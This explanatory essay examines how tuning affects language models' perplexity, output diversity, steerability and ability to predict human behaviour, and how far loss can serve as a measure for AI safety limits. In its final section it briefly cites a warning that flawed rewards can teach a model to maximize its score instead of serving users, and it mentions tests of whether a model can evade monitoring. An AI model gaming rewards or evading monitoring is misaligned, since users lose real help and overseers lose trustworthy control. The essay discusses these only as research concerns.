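The mixture argument proves that perplexity and variety need not change together. Xiao and colleagues seem to offer an example in a trained model. To prevent the one-sidedness in the coffee example, they replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards a spread of answers, so that the ideal model would suggest coffee exactly 70% of the time. They report a trade-off between matching the reward model's preferences and keeping perplexity low.

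Xiao and colleagues define perplexity over answers that each model wrote itself, so their figures are self-perplexities. For Llama 2 7B with β = 1, standard RLHF gave 4.82, while the new method gave 5.64 at one setting and 10.73 at a stronger one. They interpret lower perplexity as better performance, but a higher value may simply mean that the model's answers are less predictable, and it doesn't mean that the model predicts human-written text worse.

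Even that interpretation is uncertain, because Xiao and colleagues' measure of entropy fell from 1.05 under standard RLHF to 0.56 under the stronger setting. A few very improbable answers could explain the conflict, because they average the perplexities of separate answers. Nine answers with a perplexity of 2 and one with 90 would average 10.8. They also didn't measure loss on human text, so the experiment doesn't show whether that loss rises or falls as outputs become more varied.

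### How to detect narrowing

A tester can detect narrowing with a few measurements on the same pair of models. All of them need samples drawn at temperature 1 without removing unlikely tokens, because other settings change the distribution being tested. It is best to keep separate sets of samples drawn after a start-of-text token alone, after the openings of human-written texts, and inside the chat template.

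The first measurement is self-perplexity. If a model matched human writing exactly, its average loss on its own text would equal its loss on human text, since both would equal the entropy of human writing. Suppose both models continue the openings of news articles, and the tester also scores the real continuations:

| Model | Loss on human continuations | Loss on its own continuations |
|---|---|---|
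| Base | 2.00 nats per token | 1.95 |
| Tuned | 2.10 | 1.20 |

The loss gap is only 0.10 nats, but the tuned model's self-perplexity is 3.3, compared with 7.0 for the base model. This suggests that the tuned model's outputs cover a much smaller range. The tester should also read some samples, because a model that keeps repeating one sentence has a low self-perplexity too. Li and colleagues found that the base model remained less confident than the RLHF model even when the base model always chose its most probable token, so a low self-perplexity isn't just a sign of repetitive text.

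To check whether a model's answers resemble each other, a tester can draw 100 answers to each prompt and calculate the share that contains the most common ten-token phrase, as well as the average distance in meaning between answers, measured with embeddings. Both measures are necessary because the phrase count misses paraphrases and embeddings can miss important differences in wording. The tester should cut answers to the same length and treat prompts with one correct answer separately. If several people have answered the same prompt, their answers can serve as a standard for comparison. Rare behaviour is still easy to miss. In the mixture with 1% base text, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 samples comes from the base distribution. Repeated sampling also does not show whether a better prompt would produce other answers, though benchmarks such as Spectrum Suite test steerability as well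 as coverage.

Cross-scoring estimates both directions of KL divergence between the models. The tester has each model score the other's samples and subtracts the loss that the author of each sample had on it. Both models must receive the same prompt. The table gives the expected differences for three invented tuned models, in nats per answer:

| Tuned model | Base model's samples, scored by the tuned model | Tuned model's samples, scored by the base model |
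|---|---|---|
| Identical to the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Writes only the tenth of the base model's answers that are in the chat manner, in the same proportions | Very large | 2.3 |
| Follows the base model 1% of the time and otherwise gives a 200-token stock answer | 4.6 | About 198 |

A held-out test would expose the model that keeps only the chat manner, because that model can't predict the other nine tenths of the text. It would barely detect the model with the stock answer, which differs much only in the last column. Real models may fall between these cases. Li and colleagues trained probes on Llama 2 to predict the next few tokens. Probes built on the base model predicted the RLHF model's text better than probes built on the RLHF model predicted the base model's text. This is consistent with the tuned model having concentrated on part of the base model's range.

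The tester can also add up the loss gap from the start of each human document. In a mixture, the total rises by a few nats over the first tokens and then levels off, whereas it keeps growing if tuning has damaged predictions throughout. The document must be preceded only by a start-of-text token, and the score must include the first word. This check can't detect a narrow manner that only the chat template brings out, because the model then predicts raw documents normally from the beginning. Detecting that requires samples drawn inside the template.

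## What a perplexity score says about what the model can do

Researchers and developers use perplexity as evidence of how good a model's answers are, how well it adapts to a user, how accurately it predicts people and how capable it is in general. For tuned models, lower perplexity is only weakly linked to better results on some of these measures, and on others it goes with worse results.

### Answer quality

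A model's answers can improve while its predictions of human answers get worse. Zhou, Liu and colleagues reported this in *LIMA* (2023), after tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose during training, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but so did the scores ChatGPT gave the model's own answers. They therefore picked the final checkpoint by looking at answers to 50 development prompts. Ouyang and colleagues had likewise kept training InstructGPT after its validation loss stopped improving.

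In an invented example, someone on a web forum asks why their bread won't rise. People's replies are 40% useful advice, 40% "same problem here" and 20% jokes. The base model matches these frequencies exactly.

| Model | Useful advice | "Same problem here" | Joke | Nonsense | Loss on human replies (nats) | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 1.05 | |
| Lightly tuned | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1.47 | 0.42 |
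| Heavily tuned | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 2.77 | 1.72 |
| Damaged | 32% | 32% | 16% | 20% | 1.28 | 0.22 |

Among the three altered models, the more useful a model is, the larger its loss gap. The heavily tuned model is the best assistant but predicts the human replies worst. It almost always gives advice, so it assigns very little probability to the complaints and jokes that make up 60% of those replies. The damaged model has the smallest loss gap, but it gives useful advice less often than the base model does.

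Stack Exchange answers are more consistently useful than forum chatter, but a question usually has many good answers. A model that settles on one way of answering gives less probability to the others, which could explain the rise in perplexity that Zhou and colleagues saw.

Lower perplexity can also go with worse answers, as it did when Sukthanker and Cameron made a model run some of its layers twice.

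### Adapting to examples in the prompt

A user who wants an email in their own style can paste in a few old ones. The model then has to shift its predictions from its usual style toward the user's. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability in-context steerability and distinguishes it from using examples to bring out a skill the model already has, such as translation. With an existing skill, the model can be confident of the right answer from the start, whereas steering requires it to consider many possibilities and update them as evidence arrives.

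Suppose a survey respondent has disagreed with eight out of ten similar statements. One model starts with a 50% probability of disagreement, weighted as if it came from two earlier answers, so it now predicts disagreement with a probability of (1 + 8)/(2 + 10) = 75%. Another starts with 10%, weighted as if it came from 100 earlier answers, so it now predicts only (10 + 8)/(100 + 10) = 16%. If the respondent disagrees again, the first model's loss is 0.29 nats and the second's is 1.81.

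Sorensen and colleagues compiled Spectrum Suite, more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, to measure steerability. Some tasks contain one person's opinions, ratings or preferences. Others contain interchangeable texts, such as poems in a particular form, or random draws from a distribution such as the bell curve. A few require reasoning under uncertainty. Each task has a description and a series of outputs, and some outputs come with an input, such as the survey question a person was answering.

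Sorensen and colleagues scored the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model the description and some of the examples, measured its loss on the next output, and averaged that loss over different numbers of examples, up to the most that fit into 1,024 tokens. They used one plain format for the base models. For the tuned models, they tried that format and two chat-style ones and reported the best result, so an unsuitable prompt is unlikely to explain a poor score.

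On tasks with free-text outputs, the tuned model had a higher loss in 117 of 144 comparisons. There was no clear difference in 25, and the tuned model did better in only 2. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, tuning raised the loss of Gemma and Qwen in all 50 comparisons. Llama changed much less, with 11 increases, 11 ties and 3 improvements. The table gives some of the losses, in nats per output:

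| Output to predict | Gemma: base | Gemma: tuned | Qwen: base | Qwen: tuned | Llama: base | Llama: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's answers to the World Values Survey | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.74 | 4.35 | 1.57 | 1.76 |
| Users' requests to chatbots | 69.4 | 117 | 68.2 | 97.8 | 72.0 | 77.6 |
| Chatbots' replies | 125 | 259 | 124 | 169 | 133 | 149 |

These are totals for a whole output, so they aren't comparable with a per-token loss gap. The collection also includes some synthetic text, and chatbots wrote the replies in the last row, so the count of 117 doesn't purely measure how well the models predict human writing. The last row is still surprising, because the tuned models are meant to write such replies.

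On the survey, tuned Gemma chose the right answer almost as often as base Gemma, 40.4% compared with 42.1%. Yet its loss was 4.10 nats, far higher than the 2.30 nats from giving ten options equal probability. The tuned model put too much probability on its first choice, and the average difference between its confidence and accuracy rose from 0.015 to 0.223. Tuning worsened calibration for Gemma and Qwen on all five held-out multiple-choice datasets but improved it for Llama on four. Refitting the temperature would show how much of the rise in loss comes from overconfidence.

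On other tasks, accuracy dropped significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons, showed no significant change in 33 and rose in 7. Two of the seven gains came from predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers tune models for. Sorensen and colleagues then ran the same experiment on eight ordinary tests of ability. Accuracy rose in 8 of those 24 comparisons, stayed about the same in 13 and fell in 2. The tuned models could still use examples to answer questions that have a correct answer, so their trouble with steering isn't a general inability to learn from a prompt.

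Sorensen and colleagues don't know why tuned models lose steerability. They suggest that tuning may create expectations too strong for a few examples to override, that developers may train too heavily on tasks with one right answer, or that the models may have overfitted to particular benchmarks. Three model families are too few to show whether a model's loss gap on ordinary prose predicts how much steerability it has lost. Qwen3 14B's gap on web pages is only about 0.2 nats per token, but its survey predictions became much worse after tuning.

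### Tuning for a range of answers

Sorensen and colleagues also developed Spectrum Tuning, a method that largely avoids this damage. It starts from the base model and trains on sequences from Spectrum Suite, each with a task description followed by many examples in random order. As in instruction tuning, only the outputs count toward the training loss. The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it does best by learning from the earlier examples. Training uses each sequence only once, because repeated passes would encourage overconfidence. In a fifth of the sequences, the description is missing and the model has to infer the task from the examples.

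On free-text tasks from sources it hadn't trained on, the resulting model matched the base model's loss in 28 comparisons, did better in 4 and worse in 1. On multiple-choice tasks, its loss was lower in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. On the survey answers, the Gemma version had a loss of 1.36 nats, compared with 1.50 for the base model and 4.10 for the ordinary tuned model.

To measure output coverage, Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 requests that have many valid answers and let a program check each answer. They drew 100 answers per request at temperature 1 and counted the different valid ones. The averages over the three model families are:

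| What the prompt contained | Base | Ordinary tuned model | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Given only a description, the base models produced valid answers less than 20% of the time. The ordinary tuned models gave valid answers more than 70% of the time but kept repeating them. Models with Spectrum Tuning gave valid answers more than 60% of the time, and about half of those answers were distinct.

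Sorensen and colleagues found that models with nearly equal loss can differ widely in coverage. They compared the base model, the standard version of the method, and a version that counted only the last output of each sequence toward the training loss. All three had the same average loss to within about 1% on the held-out free-text tasks, so a tester who looked only at loss would have thought them equally good. Given only a description, the base model produced 5.8 different valid answers, the last-output version 17.1, and the standard version 36.7.

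Applying Spectrum Tuning to the ordinary tuned models instead of the base models reduced their average free-text loss from 30% to 5% above that of Spectrum-tuned base models, and their multiple-choice loss from 162% to 8% above. This took one pass through 38,800 training sequences, a tiny amount compared with pretraining, and the test tasks came from different sources. Ordinary tuning had therefore probably preserved most of the information the models needed for these tasks. Li and colleagues' RLHF models didn't catch up with their base models after further training, but those models were learning to predict much more varied text.

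Spectrum Tuning doesn't yet produce a chatbot that is also a good predictor. On standard tests of ability, models trained with it did about as well as base models and generally worse than ordinary tuned ones. People also judged Gemma's answers to two sets of 100 open-ended requests. On one set, the Spectrum-tuned model gave more distinct valid answers than the base model or the ordinary tuned model. On the other, where many requests had specific conditions such as "in five words", it did no better than the base model and often broke the conditions. Sorensen and colleagues say that giving the best single answer and giving the best range of answers may conflict so much that developers will need separate models.

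### Predicting how people answer and read

Some researchers use language models to estimate how a population would answer a survey, or how long a reader will spend on a word. Tuning makes the survey estimates considerably worse. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' probabilities with the real proportions on seven collections of target distributions, most of them from people's answers. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that is zero when two distributions are identical. The tuned model was further from the target than the untuned one in 20 of 21 comparisons. For opinion questions from surveys around the world, the divergence rose from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama. The exception was Llama's estimate of random draws from an urn, which involved no human opinions.

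An early test used reading times. People tend to slow down at words they don't expect, so a word's surprisal under a language model helps predict how long they look at it. In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) tested 26 models on two sets of English reading times, one from eye tracking and one from people pressing a key to reveal each word. For each model, they fitted two regressions to the reading times. The first used the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it, plus the surprisal of those two earlier words. The second added the surprisal of the current word. The model's predictive power is the improvement in fit from the first regression to the second.

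The table gives some results for the eye-tracking data. The perplexities are high partly because each model saw only the current sentence.

| Model | Perplexity per word: base | Perplexity per word: tuned | Predictive power: base | Predictive power: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76.4 | 153.5 | 10.33 | 8.97 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.3 | 112.1 | 8.21 | 8.67 |
| Falcon 7B | 97.9 | 131.5 | 9.08 | 11.18 |
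| Falcon 40B | 77.7 | 92.5 | 8.53 | 9.06 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 209.4 | | 15.23 | |

The smallest GPT-2 model is by far the worst predictor of text in the table but the best predictor of reading times. Base models with higher perplexity tended to predict reading times better, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) summarizes work that attributes this mainly to larger models predicting nouns, verbs and other content words better than people do. A model trained on much of the web can predict a name or technical term that makes an ordinary reader pause.

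Kuribayashi and colleagues report that tuning often reduced predictive power, but the result depends on the measure. With surprisal, predictive power rose after tuning in 8 of the 10 comparisons for Llama 2 and Falcon. With two measures of entropy, which describe how uncertain the model is before the word appears, predictive power fell in 13 of 20 comparisons. It rose after tuning more often for Falcon than for Llama 2. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that the RLHF in Llama 2's tuning might be responsible, though the two families differ in many other ways.

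Tuned models had less predictive power than base models of equal perplexity in 32 of 34 cases. Matching on perplexity makes the comparison fairer because tuning raises perplexity, which would be expected to improve predictive power, as it does among base models. Tuning made the models worse at predicting text, but their mistakes were less like a human reader's than those of a smaller base model.

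Prompting the tuned models to complete a sentence with simple grammar helped some of them, but across various prompts the tuned models still fell below the base-model trend in 448 of 468 cases. When Kuribayashi and colleagues instead asked the models to list words in order of reading difficulty, the lists had almost no relation to human reading times.

Later evidence is also mixed. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) found that tuning made models' internal representations more similar to recordings of brain activity, but Kuribayashi and colleagues note that this similarity and the match with reading behaviour do not always go together. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) compared surprisal with people's ratings of how novel a metaphor is. Tuning weakened the relation in most cases but strengthened it for Llama models on metaphors from real texts. Further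 training can also help if it targets reading behaviour directly. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) trained models on reading times, and they became better at predicting reading times in new data.

### Predicting what people will do

The largest recent test, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models from 23 families on 10,050 decisions that people made in games lasting several rounds. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In another, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, even of bad products. The others are a price negotiation and repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes.

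Each model read the rules and the history of the game up to a person's decision. Shapira and colleagues took the model's probabilities for the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject", rescaled them to add up to 1, and calculated how strongly they correlated with what people chose. They left out pairs in which either model gave these words less than 80% of its probability or both models had correlations below 0.3.

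The base model did better in 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons. Base models got plain text and tuned models got their chat templates, but this difference doesn't explain the result. Base models won about five times as often as tuned ones when both got plain text and when both got the template. In two of the games, base models still won 105 to 3 when the models were told to predict what a human would do.

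The result reversed when there was no history. In single-round games, the tuned models were the better predictors of people's choices about four times as often as the base models. They were also better about twice as often for choices between simple lotteries, and had the advantage in the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning moves predictions toward what people ought to do. In the single-round games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice, and people's choices followed that equilibrium fairly well. Over several rounds, people also react to what has happened, for example by retaliating or returning favours, and the tuned models miss more of this than the base models do.

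The count of wins exaggerates how much independent evidence there is, because the same pair of models can appear in several games and Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons. The count also doesn't show how large the differences were. The participants were playing against language models, usually without knowing it, so they may have acted differently than they would against people. Correlation also ignores some errors that affect loss. If a model's probabilities are all 20 points too high, its correlation with people's choices is the same as if the probabilities were right.

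Even so, the reversal means that a loss gap alone is not enough to choose a model. A tuned model with a higher loss on novels and news could still be better at predicting a single choice in a simple game. The base model is safer for predictions that depend on a long interaction, but a tester should check both models on decisions like those they want to predict.

### A yardstick for general ability

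In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed log-perplexity, another name for the loss, as a shared measure of AI progress. OpenAI measures it for base models on held-out code from its own software. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on this measure, that they won't cross until they meet specific goals for understanding and monitoring their models.

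Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI's own contributions.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, soon published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, similar to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokenizer. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that other labs might have to report bits per byte on a different shared dataset.

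How well perplexity indicates a model's abilities also depends on the choice of text. Pachocki acknowledges that performance on code is a poor indicator of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what OpenAI trained them on. Google DeepMind researchers also point out, in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

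On December 4, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that reinforcement learning can greatly increase a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the exchange, he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

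| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which has a much higher capability score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan also warns that developers could game a limit on loss, and might respond to one by relying more on reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its users want. He would rather combine measures such as capability benchmarks taken after tuning and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

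Pachocki and Kaplan disagree more about the policy than about the facts. Pachocki acknowledges the same weakness, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. He sees pretraining as the source of a model's potential and later training as a way to bring that potential out. On that view, pretraining loss can warn of what a model might learn to do, even if it misses much of what the finished model can do. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the company's progress then must have come from elsewhere. He also cautions that loss and ability could improve together without the lower loss causing the greater ability.

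None of these figures measures how tuning affects prediction. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss in the table because it is the loss of their base models, before any reinforcement learning. The match therefore doesn't show that o1's training left its predictions of human text intact.

The relation between loss and ability across base models also can't be used to interpret a rise in loss caused by tuning. OpenAI's loss on code fell by only 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that produced the mathematical results. Tuning has raised the loss of several open models on ordinary documents by 0.2 nats per token or more. If it did the same to the stronger model's loss on code, that loss would be 0.96, worse than that of GPT-4's base model and close to that of GPT-3.5. But nobody would expect the tuned model to be only as capable as GPT-3.5. A base model usually reaches a lower loss by learning more about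 the text and the world it describes, while a tuned model's loss can rise because it now gives more probability to helpful answers and less to the other things people write.
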